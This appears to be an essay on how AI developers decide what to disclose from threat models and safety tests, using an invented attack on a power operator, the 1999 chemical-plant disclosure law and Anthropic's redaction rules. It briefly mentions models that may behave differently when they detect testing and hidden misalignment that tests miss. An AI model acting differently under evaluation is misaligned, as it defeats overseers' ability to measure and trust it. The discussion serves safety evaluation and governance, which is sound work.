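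Swire concludes that disclosure is most useful when many third parties need the information, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to improve their defences. A developer can telephone a single power operator that is at risk, but warning 3,000 small companies that use the same system may amount to making the information public.

### Claims that a model is safe

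Some threat models contain material too sensitive even for confidential review. A developer might still want to report that its model fell below the danger threshold. A recent proposal would stop it from doing so in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain of an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report an ordinary machine-learning result usually release the code and test set, while those who report that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may offer only a few sentences of prose. The proposal, which is not conference policy, would match the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can examine.

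| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Full scientific support |
| Controlled | Public release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence to a private panel or approved auditors; a public summary with reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified support |
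| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and why nobody can review the evidence | Background only, not "below threshold" or "safe to release" |

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of the controlled tier. A research team claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test questions, which it shows only to the panel. The panel accepts the claim but reports three weaknesses. The AI system that marked the answers disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a sample, the team did not test the model as an agent that can carry out tasks with tools, and it did not check whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Readers of the public paper would learn about all three weaknesses without seeing the questions.

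The restricted tier would be uncomfortable for developers, because a developer that chose it would have to stop claiming that its model was below the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that some live tests of whether a model helps with weapons might be closed even to confidential reviewers, and a developer's most important safety claims may rest on such tests. The developer could still tighten its protections as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

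The proposal would cover few of the claims that matter now, because developers make many of them in system cards and risk reports, which they can publish without a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is plausible for research papers, but it gives a company little reason to submit a risk report. Their private panel would also start with at most five papers per conference cycle, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work. Readers of a risk report can still apply the basic rule without a panel, by giving little weight to safety claims whose evidence no outsider has seen.

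There is a good statistical argument that a claim of safety always needs more disclosure than a claim of danger. Suppose one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it catches only half, the chance is about 11%. The developer's announcement would look the same in both cases, and readers can only tell the difference if they know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A model that failed either test would certainly be dangerous, so readers would need to know much less.

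But real tests do raise false alarms. A claim of danger can lead a developer or government to restrict useful research. It may also draw attackers' interest, as American warnings about biological weapons seem to have drawn al-Qaeda's. A company might even welcome such a claim because it makes its product sound powerful. Vishwarupe and colleagues limit claims of danger too, since evidence in their restricted tier can't support a claim that a model has crossed a threshold.

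The principle is still a good guide when a developer uses a claim to justify releasing a model or relaxing its protections, because a mistake then exposes other people to harm. It also covers many announcements that sound like claims of danger, since a developer that calls its model dangerous and releases it behind safeguards is claiming that the safeguards work, and outsiders need evidence for that. Meeting the principle may be easier than it looks, because an attacker usually learns less from a record of a model failing at a dangerous task than from a record of it succeeding, although the task and marking scheme are equally sensitive in both cases.

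### What developers promise to disclose

The research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first posted in December 2025. It rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two people assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

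Scores for transparency about test results ran from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised to send summaries to the public, its staff, its board and government. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. This is a serious gap, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on what those evaluators are free to report.

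The frameworks contained little of the threat-model detail a checker would need. SaferAI found concrete scenarios or causal pathways only in Meta's and xAI's frameworks, which scored 41% and 31% for risk modelling. No developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and most did not explain why they excluded some kinds of risk.

These scores describe written promises, which can differ from practice. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. A company with good private habits but a vague framework would score too low. The researchers used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped G42, another of the companies, write its framework.

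Little of the missing information would help an attacker. An attacker could not use a company's reasons for excluding a type of risk, or its promise not to interfere with an evaluator. Google DeepMind's framework used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI research speeding up dangerously. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which is harder to check and no safer to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite another example from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Developers could tell outsiders much more before information hazards became the main obstacle.

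### Comparing open, closed and tiered release

The developer has to weigh the risk of publishing hazardous details against what outsiders lose if they are withheld. Swire's model ranks its factors only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out, but the invented case can supply some numbers.

Publishing the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes would add $2 million a year in expected damage. But the paragraph also helps explain why the developer thinks step 3 is hard, so a reader might use it to find a flaw in the threat model. If repairing that flaw would save $10 million a year, and public scrutiny has a 10% chance of finding it, then publishing would save an expected $1 million a year, half the damage it would add.

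The developer could instead show the paragraph to five vetted reviewers. Suppose they have an 8% chance of finding the flaw, worth $0.8 million, and a 5% risk of leaking the paragraph. If a leak does as much harm as publication, the expected harm is $0.1 million. Withholding the paragraph from everyone brings no gain and no added harm. The table shows the net gain per year in millions of dollars, under these assumptions and some others.

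| Assumptions | Open | Closed | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −1.00 | 0 | +0.70 |
| The detail is mostly public already | +0.80 | 0 | +0.79 |
| The detail is entirely public already | +1.00 | 0 | +0.80 |
| The reviewers all miss the same things | −1.00 | 0 | +0.07 |
| The reviewers have a 50% risk of a leak | −1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |

Tiered release is better under the original assumptions, but if most of the paragraph is already in textbooks, publishing it adds only $0.2 million of harm, and open release becomes very slightly better. Vetting reviewers also takes time and money, so the developer may as well publish.

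The value of the reviewers depends heavily on who they are. If five reviewers worked independently and each had a 1.7% chance of finding the flaw, the group would have about an 8% chance. If they all had the same training and blind spots, five would be no better than one, and the benefit would barely outweigh the risk of a leak. If the group's chance were below 1%, the developer would do better to withhold the paragraph from them. Even good reviewers would not be worth using if the risk of a leak rose above 40%.

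Publishing would match the tiered option if public scrutiny had a 27% chance of finding the flaw, which seems high for a single paragraph. However, the table omits some benefits of openness, including that outsiders can compare developers and that people take more care when they expect strangers to read their work. Both favour publishing, although they are hard to quantify.

It also leaves out defenders, who could change the result more than the reviewers do. Suppose the power operator could use the paragraph to prevent $3 million of damage a year. Publishing would then bring a net gain of $2 million. Sending the paragraph only to the reviewers and the operator would bring about $3.7 million, less any extra risk of a leak. If there were 3,000 operators to warn, that extra risk might be enough to make publishing the better choice.

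## Sorting the contents of a threat model into tiers

A long threat model may contain hundreds of details, and weighing each one from scratch would take a developer a long time. The developer can save some of that work by deciding in advance which kinds of content should go to which audience, and examining only the doubtful items individually.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, published such a scheme for biology in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a report on a biological safety test by who should read them, whereas the NeurIPS tiers limit what a developer may claim. The Forum's scheme reflects early thinking among its member companies after discussions with experts.

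| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; methods in outline; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-between organisations | Fully specified threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results*; enhancements to the model* |
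| 3. Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk means the tier may depend on the results. Enhancements are techniques, such as extra training or added tools, that testers use to get more ability out of a model.

A fully specified threat model belongs in the second tier, but the Forum advises keeping models of very severe threats "mostly private". Severity alone is a weak reason for this. In the comparison above, showing one paragraph to five vetted reviewers brought a net gain of $0.7 million a year. If the attack did 100 times as much damage, the cost of a leak and the value of finding a flaw would both rise 100-fold, so the net gain would rise to $70 million a year. A better reason is that a more dangerous document may attract more capable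 thieves, which would make a leak more likely.

Under the Forum's precautionary default, information should reach a wider audience only if there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An item that nobody has studied closely therefore stays with the smaller audience.

Test results can also change which tier an item belongs in. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if that would point attackers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts argue that a developer should disclose more whenever it claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

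If a developer decides what to publish based on the results, an attacker can learn from what is missing. Suppose the developer tests its model on all five steps of the attack on the power operator and publishes every score except the one for step 3. An attacker will guess that the model was most helpful on that step. The developer would give away less if it decided before the test to publish either all five scores or none.

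According to the scheme's notes, many experts wanted developers to publish their enhancements, but there was not enough agreement to put these in the first tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on enhancements, or general principles such as the use of tools. Even the hours alone would help a reader judge a low score. Other notes let developers withhold some details of items that the table lists as public. A developer may trim the research question if it reveals something hazardous about the threat model, leave out the branch of biology, or describe the participants only in general terms.

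The Frontier Model Forum also assigns some information to tiers for commercial reasons. The second tier covers methods that are too sensitive or too proprietary to publish, and the third covers training data partly because it is proprietary. This is awkward because the companies that drew up the scheme are the ones outsiders want to check. The Forum calls the scheme preliminary and expects to change it as AI models improve and research on information hazards advances.

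### Two later schemes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder for safety research in general, with no level for permanent secrecy. Level 0 is fully public. At level 1, researchers publish their work but redact details that would help an attacker and record why. At level 2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who will try to repeat or break the result. At level 3, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

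Navaie's default is roughly the opposite of the Forum's, so an item nobody has studied becomes public instead of staying restricted. Anyone who wants to restrict an item must write down who could misuse it and how, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether a milder measure such as redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Any omission is a reason to refuse the restriction.

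Publication can't be undone, which favours the Forum's default when an attack could be catastrophic. But a developer that withholds too much may never find out, because it won't hear from the retired engineer who would have spotted the problem with step 2. The written reasons in Navaie's scheme at least give someone a chance to catch the mistake later.

Navaie compares the ladder to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not the recipe for the drug. The comparison works well for test results but less well for threat models, because the route to harm is part of the evidence that the developer tested the right thing.

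The third scheme is less complete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants supported sharing high-level findings widely and restricting more detailed material to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested tailoring threat models to each audience's legal role and security clearance.

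That last idea is useful because two readers may each need something the other doesn't. The power operator could use the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes to retrain its staff, but it has no use for the marking scheme of the developer's test. A reviewer checking the test needs the marking scheme but may not need the operator's name.

### Structure and parameters

The workshop participants also distinguished a risk model's structure, meaning its steps and how they connect, from its parameters, meaning the numbers attached to them. They thought structure might often be more useful to share, since numbers can be more sensitive and less applicable elsewhere. But Jackson and colleagues also list "structural components" among the things to reserve for trusted bodies. The participants may have disagreed, or had different kinds of structure in mind.

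The structure of the invented threat model is five steps that all have to succeed. Nearly anyone planning an attack would come up with the same list, so publishing it adds little risk. Withholding the numbers does more harm, because a checker can't object to a figure she hasn't seen. The group could learn from the numbers that step 3 is the hardest, but people who have never worked with such a system could probably guess that. The case for withholding the numbers therefore looks weak in this example.

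A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose the developer's experts discover that the group could skip step 2 entirely, thanks to some oddity of this fictional operator. Only four steps remain:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02

The chance of success doubles to 2%, which raises the expected damage from $20 million a year to $40 million. If the group would not otherwise have found the shortcut, publishing the list of steps causes that whole increase, which is ten times what the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes adds. The group could use the shortcut without knowing any of the four probabilities, which would be of little use to anyone without the steps.

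The sensitive part of a threat model may therefore be an unexpected route, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. Structure also applies in more places than numbers do, which makes it more useful to both other researchers and attackers. For example, if 3,000 small companies share the oddity that a route exploits, the route works against all of them.

To find out which kind of structure a threat model has, the developer could ask several people with the attackers' level of knowledge to sketch an attack without seeing the model. They could use a public AI model, as the attackers would. If most of them sketch the same steps, the developer can probably publish the outline. If none of them finds the shortcut, the developer should restrict the shortcut, even if it publishes the numbers for the ordinary route.

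### Sorting the invented threat model

The table applies the three schemes to the original threat model, without the shortcut. None of the schemes was designed for power companies, so some placements are judgement calls. "Trusted readers" covers the Forum's trusted networks, Navaie's vetted outsiders and the workshop's trusted technical bodies.

| Field | Frontier Model Forum | Navaie | Workshop |
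|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Public in outline | Public | Public |
| Aim | Public in outline | Public | Public |
| Steps | Trusted readers | Public, with attack details redacted | Public in outline |
| Hardest step | Trusted readers | Public | Public |
| AI capability that would ease it | Trusted readers | Public | Public |
| Probability estimates | Trusted readers | Public | Trusted readers |
| Damage | Trusted readers | Public | Trusted readers |
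| Test task in outline | Public | Public | Not covered |
| Test materials and marking scheme | Trusted readers or private | Trusted readers | Not covered |

The schemes largely agree on the actor and the aim. The Forum doesn't list either separately, but a public report that includes the research question and the participants' background would reveal both in outline.

The schemes differ on where to place the steps, the hardest step and the AI capability, mainly because the Forum treats a fully specified threat model as a single item. Navaie redacts attack details, which would remove most of the pages under step 3 but leave the five headings. The workshop's preference for sharing structure would have much the same result. It is harder to place the statement that step 3 is the hardest. The statement contains no attack details, so it is public under Navaie's default, and it could count as a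 high-level finding under the workshop's approach. A developer worried about an attention hazard could argue for restricting it under either scheme.

The probability estimates and the damage figure are parameters, so the workshop's approach would reserve them for trusted readers. The Forum would do the same because they belong to the threat model. Under Navaie's ladder, the developer would need a reason to withhold them, and it would struggle to justify withholding the $1 billion figure. Navaie's approach seems best for both, because anyone checking the threat model needs them and they would add little to what the group could guess.

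The Forum and Navaie would both publish an outline of the test and restrict its materials. The Forum would also publish an example question with any hazardous details redacted. The full materials could fall into the Forum's second tier, as detailed methods, or its third, as a private dataset, though one of its notes allows developers to share private datasets with trusted networks too. The workshop covered risk models and did not sort the contents of tests.

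Publishing the damage figure is safe here partly because there is only one. A table of damage figures for thousands of sites would be closer to a list of targets. The US government had to deal with such a table in the late 1990s.

### The 1999 law on chemical plants

After the disaster at Bhopal in India and several large chemical accidents in the United States, Congress required the most dangerous plants to file risk management plans, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) assessment of the benefits of disclosure. Each plant had to estimate how hypothetical accidents, including a worst case, would affect the surrounding area. Congress wanted the public to see the plans, and EPA expected informed neighbours to press plants to become safer.

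More than 15,000 plants had to file plans, and EPA designed an electronic form so that it could put them online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. EPA posted the plans without the accident scenarios, but people could still use the Freedom of Information Act to request the scenarios, even as an electronic database. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) blocked these requests for a year. It required the president to assess both the added risk of attack and the safety benefits of disclosure, and then to write permanent rules.

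A year later, the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) set the rules, sorting the scenarios field by field. Ten kinds of item could go online, including the assumed wind speed, the physical state of the chemical and the safety systems that would limit a release. Twelve could not, including the name and quantity of the chemical, the distance it would spread and the number of people living within that distance. The duration of a release could go online for the worst case, where it was a fixed and widely known value, but not for the alternative scenarios.

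Some people objected that information about safety systems would help attackers. EPA and the Department of Justice published it anyway, because similar information was already online and residents could use it in discussions with the plants. The agencies agreed that the public would benefit from knowing the names of the chemicals, but withheld them because an attacker could combine the names with other information.

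Anyone could still read the withheld items on paper in one of at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors had to show photo identification and sign in. They could take notes but not copies, and could see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those that might affect the area where they lived or worked. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 plants. The limit mainly prevented people from compiling a national list, since someone who had already chosen a plant would need only one visit. The EPA and the Department of Justice relied on the identification check to deter people who had already chosen a plant.

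The same concern about compilation explains some rules that would otherwise seem odd. Officials could tell a public meeting what a local plant's scenario contained, but they could not hand out the official form or the database, or publish a state or national ranking of plants based on the data. Researchers could receive the data with the plants' names but could not pass it on. EPA also planned an online tool that would show whether a possible release could reach an address, without naming the plant, so residents would know whether they had a reason to visit a reading room.

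A developer could adopt the distinction between a single case and a compilation. For example, it might tell each of several power operators about that operator's weak point but refuse to publish a ranked list of the weak points.

There is little evidence on results. EPA and the Department of Justice said they could not quantify either the risks or the benefits in advance. They restricted the data partly because publishing them would raise the risk of an attack immediately, while safety improvements would take time. The restriction was incomplete, since many plants had included some of the scenario data in summaries that were already online.

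Few people seem to have used the reading rooms. About twenty years later, EPA asked selected state and local agencies how many members of the public had come to read the scenarios, and learned that very few had. According to the consultancy Primatech, EPA eventually concluded that reading rooms and local committees were "not realistic avenues for public access to information". Low use might mean that the rules deterred attackers, but it also means that few residents got the benefit Congress intended. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the restrictions prevented an attack.

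EPA removed its online tool for the plans in April 2025, and EPA (2026) then proposed a new rule on chemical accidents. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks changes to government environmental information, commented that EPA has not substantiated its claim that security requires the proposed cuts in access. The California Attorney General has joined the call to restore the tool. The reading-room rules remain in force (eCFR, *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*).

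### How sorting goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to restrict a whole category because some of it is dangerous. The Forum's entry for fully specified threat models risks this, since it would restrict the $1 billion figure along with the marking scheme. A developer can check for this mistake by picking 20 withheld items at random and asking someone who understands attacks to write a sentence on how an attacker could use each one. If most of the answers are blank or vague, the category is too broad. RAND's experience with maps suggests that this could happen often.

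Combined items cause the opposite problem. EPA and Department of Justice call this a "mosaic" concern, and they noticed that people could use some of the items describing a release to calculate others describing its effects. The same thing can happen with the power operator. Suppose the developer withholds only the 10% chance of success at step 3, but publishes the other four chances and the overall chance of 1%. A reader can recover the missing number by division:

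0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1

Also withholding the overall chance would not help if the developer published the expected damage of $20 million a year, the two attempts and the $1 billion per success, because a reader could calculate the 1% from these figures. Readers can infer as much from words as from numbers. The Forum's scheme restricts the hardest step but publishes an outline of the test, and a reader who learns that volunteers tried to understand a mock system can guess which step worried the developer.

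The developer can test for this problem by giving an outsider the public version, its earlier reports and an AI model, and asking them to reconstruct what is missing. It should repeat the test with the versions it sends to different trusted readers, since two of them might compare notes. If the outsider succeeds, the developer has to withhold more or accept that the original item is public. Withholding more can gradually lead to withholding the whole category, so it may be better to publish the 10% after all.

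Sorting can also go out of date. A restricted item may later appear in textbooks, or the power operator may replace the system that the item describes. Signs of outdated sorting are a review date that has passed or was never set, and withheld items that public AI models now readily supply. The 1999 law required the president to re-evaluate the rules within six years but set no date for another review, and the rules still provide for paper copies in reading rooms.

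The AI schemes differ in whether they say when a restriction should be reviewed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share details of a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months, but it sets no such limit for threat models. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering every restriction, and a public log entry that gives the date and the kind of material withheld. Outsiders could then see when a review was overdue.

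Workshop participants generally preferred reviews prompted by events. Jackson and colleagues mention examples such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results and the failure of a core assumption. They warn that a fixed schedule alone could be too slow when things change quickly and wasteful when they don't. But an event can only prompt a review if someone notices it, so it is useful to set a date as well. The developer might review the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes after a year, or sooner if the operator replaces its system.

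A review should also cover the public items. A description of step 3 that was useless to beginners may become useful as AI models improve. The developer can then leave that description out of the next report, along with any new detail that would make the old one easier to use.

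## Writing the public version

Once a developer has decided which details to keep from the public, it has to write a document that still makes sense without them. It can replace a passage with a mark, so readers know that something is missing. Or it can restate the passage in more general terms, which keeps the argument readable, but readers may not realise that the developer left anything out.

### One paragraph written three ways

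The paragraph on newcomers' mistakes, from the threat model for the power operator, shows the difference. In the full version it might read:

> Of 20 volunteers with only the internet, 2 understood the mock system within five days. Of the other 18, 15 mistook the blue panel, which only displays readings, for the controls and never tried the grey panel, which runs everything else. A model that pointed this out would remove most of the difficulty of step 3. We count a model as dangerous if at least 4 of 20 volunteers who use it succeed.

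A checker could use these details to correct the developer's estimate. She might know that the operator's real blue panel has a large sign marking it as display-only. The volunteers would then have struggled with a problem that real attackers would not face, and the developer's 10% chance of success at step 3 would be too low. If the true chance is 30%, the whole attempt succeeds 3% of the time and the expected damage is $60 million a year, not $20 million. But the group would also learn from the paragraph which panel to use, so the developer hesitates to publish it.

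A restated version might read:

> Few volunteers who had only the internet understood the mock system. Most of the others misread it in the same way, and a model that corrected them would make step 3 much easier. We count a model as dangerous if it substantially raises the success rate.

The group now learns only that newcomers tend to misread the system somehow. The checker loses nearly everything, because she can't tell whether "few" means 2 volunteers in 20 or 20 in 200, or how large a rise would count as substantial. She also can't tell from the text that the developer has exact answers to both questions.

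The redacted version cuts two sentences and keeps the rest:

> Of 20 volunteers using only the internet, 2 understood the mock system within five days. Of the other 18, 15 made the same mistake. [Two sentences redacted for public safety: which part of the system they misread.] A model that pointed out this mistake would remove most of the difficulty of step 3. We count a model as dangerous if at least 4 of 20 volunteers who use it succeed.

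The group gains about as much from the redacted version as it would from the restatement, plus a sign that the developer thinks the mistake is worth hiding. The checker still can't ask about the blue panel, but she can check whether the test is big enough. Suppose a model triples each volunteer's chance of success, from 10% to 30%. With only 20 volunteers, there is about an 11% chance that fewer than four succeed and the developer wrongly passes the model. If the model only doubles the chance of success, that risk rises to about 41%. With 200 volunteers and a threshold of 40 successes, a model that tripled the chance would almost never pass. Only the redacted version lets readers find this weakness, and anyone who has taken a statistics course could do it.

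The restatement was harmful mainly because it dropped the numbers, which were of little use to the group. The developer could have written that 15 of the 18 "misread the same part of the system", kept every figure, and noted that the full version names the part. This would read more smoothly than the redacted version and give the checker just as much information.

### When each technique works better

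Removal is best for details the argument doesn't depend on, such as a name, a setting or a marking scheme, because readers can still follow the reasoning. When sensitive material runs through a whole chapter, readers will struggle to follow what is left after removal, and a general account of the chapter would serve them better.

A good public version can leave out a sensitive detail and lose very little useful information. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous answers about weapons and exempts some customers who need such answers for legitimate work. In its February risk report, Anthropic disclosed that "a major life sciences company" could use up to 10,000 of these exemptions. Someone judging the risk needs to know the number and the kind of customer far more than the name. The name could help a thief choose which accounts to target. Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets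 for leaked access keys from exempt organisations.

Readers lose more from another restatement in the same report. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone develop a known biological weapon. Anthropic reports that the testers noted substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the path to acquiring one, along with errors that would still stop many actors. It matters a great deal whether those parts included the hardest step. Anthropic had good reason not to list the parts, because a list would show attackers where to use a model. But it could have said whether the hardest step was among them. That would have told attackers something, but much less than a list.

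Restatement also works well for describing defences. On the web page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists its security plans from October 2024, in what it calls a high-level description meant to inform readers without weakening its defences. One plan is to set out decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. A thief who reads this learns that some files may be fake, but not which ones, and may decide not to attempt the theft. The statement is also specific enough for an auditor to check later whether the decoys exist.

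### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic aims to keep redactions in its risk reports to a minimum and gives four grounds for them. The last column applies each ground to the invented case.

| Ground | Anthropic's examples | In the power operator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Export controls, national security restrictions, contracts with third parties | A plan of the site that the operator supplied in confidence |
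| Intellectual property | Technical details of models, training methods, trade secrets | Extra training that improved the model's score |
| Public safety | Information that someone could exploit to cause harm | Which panel newcomers misread |
| Privacy | Personal privacy of individuals | The volunteers' names |

The policy's grounds for redaction "include but are not limited to" the four listed, so Anthropic could redact a passage for some other reason. The legal ground also covers contracts, which a developer signs by choice. If the developer promised a supplier confidentiality, it would have a legal reason to withhold whatever the supplier told it.

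Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. Anthropic says the February report already met the new requirement.

In that report, the part on safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons has seven marked redactions. Five are footnotes saying that some content is missing, on subjects such as how Anthropic vets exempt users and how it looks for jailbreaks on the dark web. One is an entire section, and one is an item in a list of recent changes to the safeguards. Six of the seven give public safety as the reason. The list item says only "[Redacted]", which the rule permits because giving a reason is an aim rather than a duty.

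Readers can't tell from the footnotes whether a word or a page is missing. Anthropic could add the approximate length and subject of each missing passage, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their sample test question. These details would rarely help an attacker, but they would help readers decide which gaps to worry about.

### Whether readers can tell which redactions matter

Anthropic uses a two-part test to distinguish redactions that make it impossible to judge a report's conclusion from those that hide things hardly anyone needs. A report is "significantly redacted" if the redactions omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall level of risk, and if, as a result, someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

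Insiders apply the test, although it is framed in terms of an outside reader. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose the board) judges it to be. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version meets the definition. A significantly redacted report on a sufficiently capable model must go to an outside reviewer.

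A member of the public can apply only part of this test. She can tell when she can't assess a conclusion, and she can often see which conclusion a gap affects. In February, Anthropic judged that the remaining risk from known weapons is very low. That judgement depends heavily on its safeguards, because Anthropic keeps its strongest models under extra protections, and the seven gaps are in the part about safeguards. An outsider can reasonably suspect that at least some of those gaps matter.

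But she can't tell how much they matter without knowing what is in them. In the redacted paragraph about the power operator, the two missing sentences matter if the real blue panel has a warning sign and the mock one does not. If the panels are identical, the checker could have reached the right conclusion without them. The public text would be the same in both cases. She is also likely to miss any omission that left no mark, and may feel able to assess the conclusion because she doesn't know what is missing.

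The blogger thezvi worked through Anthropic's August report and found many of its claims about hidden misalignment (bad behaviour that tests have not exposed) "hard to evaluate as an outsider", singling out two. Both concern Anthropic's training processes, according to its table of contents, and its policy gives training methods as an example of what it redacts. Such redactions may explain the difficulty, though some of these claims would be hard to judge even with full information. thezvi still came away with a moderately better view of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

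A public reader cannot directly test that presumption. When METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. METR still found that the section relied substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. A rule that applies only to redactions may not cover such evidence, since a developer can refer to a test without putting the results in the full version. A developer could also write the full version in general terms from the start and truthfully report that it removed nothing.

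Whole incidents can disappear in the same way. For the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it, so readers at least learned that an incident had been left out, though a company's own AI model is hardly an independent reviewer.

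Even the full version contains only what the developer knows. For eleven months from May 2025, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web reports that 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. The February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic discovered the problem only in April 2026, so publishing the February report without redactions would not have exposed it.

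A developer can test materiality more directly than Anthropic's rules require. It could give the public version to a few outside researchers and ask each to estimate the risk, then show them the full version and ask again. If they put the chance that the power operator's test would miss a dangerous model at 10% before and 40% after, the redactions are material, even if the developer thinks otherwise. If the estimates barely move, the developer has reasonable evidence that the public version is good enough. The researchers would have to keep the full version secret, and they should not have seen it before.

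### Comparing descriptions of the same threat

Readers can catch some problems by comparing public documents. Anthropic describes the threat from known chemical and biological weapons in both its February risk report and its July policy, and the policy also describes the threat from novel ones.

| Field | Known weapons, February report | Known weapons, July policy | Novel weapons, July policy |
|---|---|---|---|
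| Actor | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Harm | Catastrophe, with priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
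| Bottleneck | Knowledge, skill and automation | Not named | Expertise that perhaps a few hundred leading specialists have |
| Test | Planning trial, expert red-teaming, virology tasks, question sets | Not fixed in advance | Not fixed in advance |
| Stated omissions | Seven marked gaps in the part on safeguards | None | None |

The two accounts of known weapons don't quite match. The report defines the actors mainly by their resources, while the policy defines them mainly by their education. A well-funded group of science graduates would fit the policy's description but not the report's. This could affect the test, because a developer would choose different volunteers to represent each group. A checker could point out the mismatch without seeing anything confidential.

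Anthropic has also changed its account of novel weapons. The February report covered damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the policy now also covers damage comparable to COVID-19. This broadens the harm described, but Anthropic has narrowed its threshold for the help an AI model must give. A reader who noticed only one of these changes could easily misjudge whether Anthropic had become stricter.

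The February report also gives a reason for ranking biological threats above chemical ones. Anthropic expects that causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. Publishing this reasoning lets experts on chemical weapons dispute it and gives attackers little practical help.

Anthropic is harder to compare with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks lacked concrete scenarios when SaferAI scored them. A reader could not fill in most rows of the table above from a document that says only that a model must not give serious help with biological weapons.

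### Ways a public version can fail

A developer may say that it removed a passage for safety when the real reason was commercial. This claim is convenient because few readers will press a company to publish something it calls dangerous. Suppose the developer spent only two days trying to get the best performance out of its model before testing it on the mock system, and removed that fact "for public safety". The fact would be useless to an attacker, but it would lead a checker, and perhaps a customer, to conclude that the model's low score meant little.

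Outsiders can rarely prove that a redaction is labeled falsely, partly because there may be more than one reason for it. For example, naming the life sciences company with 10,000 exemptions might help a thief, but the company may also prefer not to appear in a report about weapons. Readers could trust these decisions more if developers gave every reason for each redaction.

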